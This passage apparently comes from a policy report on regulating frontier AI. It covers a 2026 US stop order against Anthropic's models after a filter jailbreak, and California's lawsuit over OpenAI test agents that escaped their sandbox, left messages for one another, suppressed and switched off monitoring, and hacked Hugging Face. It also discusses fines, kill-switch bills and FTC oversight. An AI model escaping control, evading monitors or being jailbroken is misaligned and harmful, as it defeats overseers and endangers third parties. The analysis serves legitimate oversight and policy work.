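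Evidence also comes from the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. The overall effect faded by the end of the year but lasted in advertising, which regulators scrutinised most.

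Frontier AI differs from that market because the main barrier to entry is already high. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure grew by $14.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Compliance work costing $10 million will not deter a rival that can raise the billions needed to compete. Most of the American rules and bills also apply their heavier duties only to companies above a revenue or spending threshold, and the Kill Switch bill would require officials to consider the burden on small businesses when deciding whom it covers.

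Delay harms smaller companies more. A month of extra testing would be an annoyance to Google but could bankrupt a start-up with three months of cash left. The AI Act has no revenue threshold. Its maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is larger, so the €15 million figure matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Trout put the annual revenue of the French developer Mistral at about $30 million in mid-2025, so the maximum fine would then have taken at least half a year's sales. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate and would be unlikely to impose the maximum on a small company, but the company's investors will still notice it.

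The flat American fines also fall hardest on the smallest companies they cover and deter the largest least, though the largest train most of the models that worry legislators. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that has just reached SB 53's $500 million threshold, and 0.002 per cent for a company a hundred times larger. Setting fines as a percentage of revenue, with no fixed minimum, would remove the largest companies' advantage without relaxing any safety requirement.

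## Orders to correct, withhold or shut down a model

A *stop order* requires one named developer to withhold, suspend or shut down a model. Unlike a fine, it does not let the developer pay and keep the model running. The United States first used such an order against a frontier model in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it cut off all users of both models.

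### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with filters that blocked requests connected with hacking.

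Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its filters. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

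Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter did not mention a shutdown. Failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which quoted the letter.

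Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal powers the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately and without public consultation, and officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

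An export restriction on foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a "foreign person" in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Checking who logs in would not have been enough, since many requests come from software that customers have built on top of a model, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out. The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

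### The evidence for the order

Anthropic objected that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor flaws that were already publicly known. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow ones would halt nearly all new releases.

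Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had a large commercial interest in those results, but outside experts mostly agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

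David Sacks, a White House adviser, made most of the government's public case. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon. A senior official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

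In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the government had based the order on its evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre. But Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers did not share the concern behind the order, at least by the end of June.

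The order also went beyond Amazon's evidence. A jailbreak of Fable 5's filters revealed little about Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to trusted organisations. Officials had a separate concern about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Lutnick's stated concern, that the models could reach foreign military intelligence, fits this history better than it fits the jailbreak.

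### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he could change the list at any time. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day.

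In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding too.

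The filter blocked one jailbreaking technique, and Anthropic still expected people to find others. The government must therefore have accepted less than the jailbreak-proof model that some officials had reportedly demanded at first. It never published the standard it applied, so other developers could not use the case to work out how secure their own models had to be.

Anthropic resisted an informal demand all afternoon, but then took less than five hours to carry out a legal order it thought was mistaken. It could cut off customers centrally because it hosted the models itself or supplied them through a few cloud companies, and it faced criminal penalties if it did not comply. This shows that a government can get a model off the market quickly, but gives much less evidence about whether a company could find and stop every copy in its own laboratory.

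The quality of the order is harder to defend. Lutnick's letter set no end date, gave Anthropic no technical evidence to answer, and covered foreigners from every country. Still, a few days' pause was reasonable even on weak evidence, given the possible harm, and Amazon had no obvious financial reason to damage a company it partly owned. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, but only Anthropic received an order. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

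### The dispute with the Pentagon

Some observers thought the order was political because the administration had already punished Anthropic that year. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which prevented defence contractors from using the models in their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

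Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the June order. But according to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Hegseth's remark does not prove that Lutnick acted for political reasons, and the government later restored access. The government could have answered the suspicion of a political motive more convincingly by publishing a standard and applying it to other developers' models.

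### Was access to the model an export?

The most serious legal objection is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receives a reply, but never gets the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown noted that three of the export bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. The House had also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau authority over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that authority.

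The government's best argument rests on *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreigners can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access could amount to exporting it slowly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule expressly leaves out that version. Since the rule doesn't cover software just because someone could laboriously copy it, it is hard to see why it should cover access to a model for that reason.

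Rozenshtein thought the order at least had a plausible legal framework, but he was writing before the letter's full text was public. The text showed that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, yet covered every foreign person in the world. Such a mismatch is hard to challenge in court because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from most of the usual grounds for suing a federal agency. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that it dropped the case after access returned. The government therefore kept the power to issue such orders without a judge having examined it.

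Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations, the criteria for restoring access and the date officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one.

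### Other ways to design a stop order

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before asking for measures against a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". Before making any request, it can hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding. Although the Act calls these measures requests, a developer that ignores one can be fined.

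President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. According to ML Strategies, it tells agencies to create a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to models that meet classified thresholds for hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. In July, however, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the voluntary path. Because Kessler is in charge of export controls, developers may not feel free to refuse.

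Congress is considering two bills that would create powers to compel AI developers, the American AI Security Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and Anthropic has privately circulated a third. Anthropic's draft, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would let the government block a model's release or use only if it persuaded a federal judge in Washington. The table compares these designs with the June letter, on the assumption that Congress would leave developers their usual right to challenge a federal agency in court.

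| Power | What justifies it | Who decides | Time limits | How a developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | An "unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence | The Commerce Department | None | Very limited court review |
| AI Act, Article 93 | For measures against systemic risk, serious concern after an evaluation | The European Commission | No fixed limit | A hearing first, unless the matter is urgent, then the EU's courts |
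| June executive order | Nothing, since it creates no power to stop a model | The developer | Up to 30 days of early access | It can decline to take part |
| American AI Security Act | The planned release of a covered model | The National Security Agency, through its recommendations | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Ordinary court review |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting other officials | The developer reports incidents within 15 days | Ordinary court review |
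| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Outside evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | A defence in court, then an appeal |

The designs differ most in what officials must show before they act. The export letter requires only an official's judgement about a future risk. Under the Kill Switch bill, officials can act only after an incident, which is easier to prove than a future risk, but by then it may be too late. Anthropic's draft also lets officials act on future risk, but only if the danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

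Anthropic's draft would have ruled out the June letter, because Commerce would have had to go to a judge and no other agency could have suspended the models. The company benefits from that. The government could still act quickly, because federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. An order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. In June, this process would have required the government to put its evidence about Fable 5 in writing and to justify keeping the model offline after two weeks. The draft's high threshold is a bigger problem. A jailbreak that exposes minor flaws would not meet it, and a much more worrying one might not either if the government could not connect it to a particular disaster.

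### Which powers would have reached the Hugging Face attack

Most of these powers apply when a developer sells or releases a model, whereas the attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI. The unreleased prototype that led it would have escaped nearly all of them:

| Power | The prototype | GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | Poor fit, since an internal test is not an export, though the letter could bar foreign staff | Could cut off foreign customers without ending the test |
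| AI Act, Article 93 | Probably not, because OpenAI never put it on the market | Yes in principle, but only from 2 August |
| June executive order | No | No |
| American AI Security Act | No, because OpenAI never meant to release it | Only through the review before its release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, because OpenAI did not offer it to others | Doubtful |
| Anthropic's draft | Possibly | Possibly |

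Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, but the bill would probably not have covered it. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", Broadband Breakfast noted, and this one began in such a test. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company. But the bill is also limited to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If officials counted each new model as a separate system, it would have no earnings from the previous year, so GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt in July and Fable 5 in June.

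The revenue test makes sense for keeping small companies out, but it should apply to the developer, not the model. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, loss of control is enough to justify an order, even without deaths or damage. The sponsors could therefore cover another attack like this one by narrowing the exclusion for tests and including internal models.

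Anthropic's draft might have applied because it covers orders to stop a model's use as well as its release. A judge would have had to accept that "use" includes a developer's own experiments, and that hundreds of agents cooperating to break into companies posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster. Whether they posed such a risk is arguable, since the agents did limited damage at Hugging Face but showed skills that could cause far more damage at a hospital or power grid.

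Controls on which companies could buy GPT-5.6 could not have prevented the attack either, because the danger came from OpenAI's own use of the model. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House asked OpenAI in late June to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but objected to making the process a long-term default. At that time, agents in OpenAI's tests were already leaving messages for one another.

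### When supervisors wait too long

Officials can also fail by not giving an order when they have good reason to. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, describes one such case in detail. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It had broken its own limits on this risk on and off since 2017. In 2022 it brought its figures back within the limits by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits, which lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds it held.

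In 2021 supervisors issued six findings about Silicon Valley Bank's plans for raising cash in an emergency, but still rated that part of its business satisfactory. They did not issue a formal finding on interest rate risk until November 2022. They were preparing to lower the bank's rating when it collapsed. They also spent about seven months drafting an informal agreement to make the bank improve its risk management, but never delivered it. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

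Staff told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before they acted. The demand for more evidence helped delay action against the bank. Critics of the Fable order would naturally demand more evidence too, and a law written to prevent another hasty order could easily cause the same kind of delay.

Nobody can calculate the danger of a new model the way bank supervisors could calculate how much the bonds would lose if interest rates rose by a given amount. That uncertainty makes it even easier for AI officials to keep asking for another test.

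A law can reduce both errors by requiring less proof at first and more as an order continues. For example, officials could suspend a model for seven days on credible evidence of serious danger if they gave the developer written reasons. To extend the suspension to 30 days, they would have to test the model and convince a judge that the danger was real. A longer ban would require a full hearing. The law could also make some steps automatic. A developer that missed a deadline to fix a serious fault would have to restrict the model unless a senior official publicly decided otherwise. By contrast, the bank's supervisors could leave their findings unresolved without anyone having to make a decision.

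This arrangement would have let the government withhold Fable 5 over the first weekend, when it was least certain about the jailbreak. By the second week, the government would have needed to answer Anthropic's claim that older models could do the same things. Secret evidence would make that hearing harder, but judges already review classified material in private, and a lawyer with a security clearance could challenge the evidence for the developer.

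### What a stop order cannot undo

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the weights had stayed on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. The developer of an *open-weight* model, by contrast, publishes the weights for anyone to download. A government can order the developer and hosting sites to remove the files, and can forbid cloud companies to run the model, which makes it harder to find and more expensive to use. But the government cannot delete the copies people already have, and those people can remove the safeguards. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta later requested that copies be taken down, but they continued to circulate.

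The American AI Security Act would allow a model's release by default if officials missed their deadline for reviewing it. Officials could still ask for the withdrawal of a model like Fable 5 under some other power, but the default is much riskier for open-weight models, whose release could be permanent even if the review were only a day late. The bill should therefore require the government's clearance before a developer publishes the weights of a model with dangerous abilities.

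American orders also have limited force abroad. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model, reproduced the findings that worried officials about Fable 5. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, told Thomas and colleagues that the administration had not said how it would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards. Stopping an American model does little if criminals can switch to a similar one the same day, though it still helps if the model is much more capable than the alternatives.

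Shutting down a model does not remove what users have already obtained from it, even if the model never left its developer's servers. People had used Fable 5 for three days before Anthropic switched it off. If any of them had obtained working attack code, they still had it on 13 June. Nolan relayed a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but their evidence was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it. Anthropic was keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. An order to search those records could have tested the suspicion. A stop order should normally require the developer to preserve logs so that it can identify and warn victims.

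Shutting down a model can also cause harm. The trusted organisations that received Mythos 5 were using it to find and repair flaws in their software, and they lost it overnight while attackers kept whatever tools they had. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Politicians in France called the episode a warning against depending on technology that another government can switch off. Customers could move to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was allowed to keep running. Two weeks later, the government agreed to let vetted defenders use Mythos 5. Allowing this from the first day would have avoided much of the damage.

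## Lawsuits that ask a court to change a developer's practices

A government with no power to issue a stop order can still ask a judge to order a developer to change its practices. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did this on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He wants an *injunction*, a court order to do or stop doing something. A company that disobeys one is in contempt of court and faces further penalties. Both of Bonta's claims rest on state laws much older than AI.

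### Laws that predate AI

Public nuisance law grew out of problems such as blocked roads and polluted streams. In California, a nuisance is anything that injures health or interferes with people's enjoyment of life or property, and it is public if it affects a considerable number of people at once. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable, so the judge weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct. The state does not have to show that anyone broke a specific safety rule.

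Governments have had mixed success in using nuisance law against whole industries. In 2014 a California judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. An appeals court narrowed the judgment, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the case began. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it did not think nuisance law covered the sale of lawful products. That objection does not apply to Bonta's claim, which concerns OpenAI's experiments rather than a product on sale. His claim resembles a traditional nuisance case, in which a factory's fumes drift onto its neighbours' land.

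His other claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice is unlawful if it violates another law, but it can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. It is fraudulent if it is likely to mislead the public, whether or not the company meant to mislead anyone. Most states have similar consumer-protection laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal one. Under the federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

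These civil laws fit the attack better than criminal law does. Hacking is a federal crime, but the main offences require intentional access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to access Hugging Face's systems.

Private groups can also use the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They allege that AI agents acted without human control in a series of incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. Since 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups that the incidents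 did not directly affect.

### California's case against OpenAI

At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information that he can make before deciding whether to sue. The California Attorney General's Office described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued the company about seven weeks later.

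No court has tested the allegations in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure, closely monitored sandboxes, while it failed to follow its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

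According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number means little without knowing what counted as losing control, which could range from an agent posting a message where it shouldn't to one taking over a server. The state's examples include serious ones, such as access to non-public data on Australian government websites and an attack that gained administrator control of critical OpenAI systems.

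OpenAI's own chronology gives some support to the claim of foreseeability, since its agents had already reached the internet in May and staff had learned of the message board in June. The claim of deception depends more on what OpenAI told the public, and when. A statement can be likely to mislead even if the person who made it believed it, so if OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board, that would be a weaker defence than it might seem.

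The state also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. It alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026).

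Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can hold many briefings and still hand over few documents. A judge could largely settle the matter by comparing what the subpoenas demanded with what OpenAI produced. Bonta could have brought a smaller case that only asked a court to enforce the subpoenas. By filing the broader lawsuit, he gained the right to *discovery*, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.

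OpenAI's main public defence is that the lawsuit singles it out for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", as its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. The argument has some force, because Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations and California has not sued Anthropic. But if every major lab knew about the problem, OpenAI can less easily claim that the attack surprised it.

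The Associated Press reports that Bonta used some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing an October statement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and research published a month later on why more capable models are harder to supervise. The disclosures are legitimate evidence, but using them this way gives other developers an incentive to publish less. A judge could reduce that incentive by treating prompt disclosure as grounds for a smaller penalty.

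### SB 53 is not one of the claims

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provision of the Civil Code but not SB 53, and the state did not make SB 53 a separate claim. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because violating it would be an "unlawful" business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The allegation that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies resembles an SB 53 violation, if those policies were part of the framework the company had to publish.

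One likely reason is that SB 53 provides for civil penalties but does not mention injunctions, which the Unfair Competition Law expressly allows. The older law is also easier to apply to these events because it covers misleading statements about ordinary security and, unlike SB 53, has no exception for statements made in good faith.

OpenAI could argue that the legislature set the rules for frontier developers in SB 53 and that a judge should not add more. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another statute permits, but that a legislature does not permit conduct just by failing to ban it. No provision of SB 53 permits a developer to test hacking agents in an insecure sandbox, so this defence looks weak.

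The older laws are also more likely to survive action by Congress. If the FRONTIER Act passed with its exception for states' general laws, California might lose much of SB 53 but still be able to bring a case like this one. Such a case would be a poor substitute, because SB 53 specifies in advance what developers must publish and report, while a judge applying nuisance law decides after the event whether a developer acted unreasonably.

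### What a judge could order

The money at stake depends on how the court counts violations. IBTimes UK reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI takes in about every four minutes. If the court instead counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. Californian courts have sometimes counted violations broadly. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

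The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. These would be hard to calculate, because OpenAI never sold the prototype and so earned nothing directly from it. The state would have to show how much the unsafe testing saved the company or how much sooner it brought other models to market.

California is suing OpenAI for an injunction that would cover monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Bonk (2026) in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. A judge would have to turn those aims into instructions precise enough to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an FTC order that required a medical laboratory to adopt a "reasonably designed" data security programme, because the order did not tell the company to stop any specific act and gave judges no clear way to decide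 whether it had complied. The ruling does not bind California's courts, but any judge who has to decide whether a company is in contempt will face the same problem.

An injunction that said only "test your agents safely" would therefore fail. A workable one might forbid OpenAI to run agents without their usual safeguards on any network with a route to the internet. It might also require OpenAI to suspend a test within an hour of an alarm about forbidden communication, and to resume it only after a named senior employee approves. These instructions would have covered the June alarm, but they would become outdated as agents found new ways out, so the order would need a procedure for changing them.

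An order to monitor agents would be harder to write. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If an injunction required only "continuous monitoring", OpenAI could comply with a monitor that its agents can switch off. The judge could instead require regular tests in which staff plant forbidden behaviour in the logs and record how often the monitor detects it.

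### Florida and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, over harm to people who use ChatGPT, especially children. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company hid serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Florida also wants an injunction that would put the company under third-party oversight. By mid-November at least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

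Florida named Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant alongside five OpenAI companies. If the state won an injunction against him personally, he could not treat violating it as merely a company expense. An outside overseer would be more useful to Florida than a fixed list of banned answers, since OpenAI changes ChatGPT constantly. But the overseer would need access to conversations that users believe are private, and the judge would have to limit that access.

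The FTC is investigating the whole industry. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation was still open in mid-November, and Myrow noted that such investigations can take years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. Instead, it usually negotiates a 20-year order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. The agency's experience with Facebook is a good guide to what such an order might achieve.

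### Twenty years of supervision for Facebook

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private, then repeatedly sharing it or making it public. Facebook settled without paying a fine, and the settlement order took effect in August 2012. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. It hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

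PwC's first assessment, in 2013, examined Facebook's data-sharing arrangements with Microsoft and BlackBerry and found only limited evidence that Facebook had checked how the two companies used the data. The public version of the report left this out, and users learned of it from the *New York Times* in 2018. The finding was accurate, but for five years it lacked the publicity that might have forced Facebook to act on it.

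PwC missed a much larger problem. A researcher had used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million people, including those who installed it and their friends, and had passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015 and did not tell the FTC. PwC nevertheless concluded in its report for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The public learned the scale of the problem only in March 2018, through journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

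The order made that failure more likely. Facebook chose the controls that PwC checked, and PwC could rely heavily on what Facebook's managers said about them. Facebook had to send the FTC the first assessment, but later ones only if the agency asked. A control can also work as described without addressing the danger. For instance, Facebook could check that every outside developer had accepted its data rules without checking whether the developers followed them.

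The FTC reopened the matter after the Cambridge Analytica reports. In July 2019 it announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for breaking the 2012 order, and a federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020. The agency alleged that Facebook first broke the order within four months, by removing a warning that users' friends could pass their data to apps. The penalty came more than six years after this alleged breach. It equalled about 9 per cent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and Facebook's share price rose when news of the amount leaked.

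The new order changed the assessor's work as well as the penalty:

| | 2012 order | 2019 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The assessor could rely heavily on managers' statements | The assessor must gather and test evidence itself |
| Reports | Every two years, with later reports sent to the FTC only on request | Every two years, plus quarterly reports to a committee of the board |
| Personal responsibility | None for the chief executive | Mark Zuckerberg must certify compliance every quarter |
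| Incidents | No general duty to report them | A report within 30 days if an incident affects 500 or more users |

These changes seem to have helped, because this time the assessor produced evidence that officials could use. In 2023 the FTC cited the new assessor's findings of gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme when it proposed to tighten the order again. Meta (formerly Facebook) disputed the agency's case. The findings do not prove that users' data became safer. Two of the five commissioners had voted against the 2019 settlement, partly because it did not change the business model through which Facebook profited from collecting so much data.

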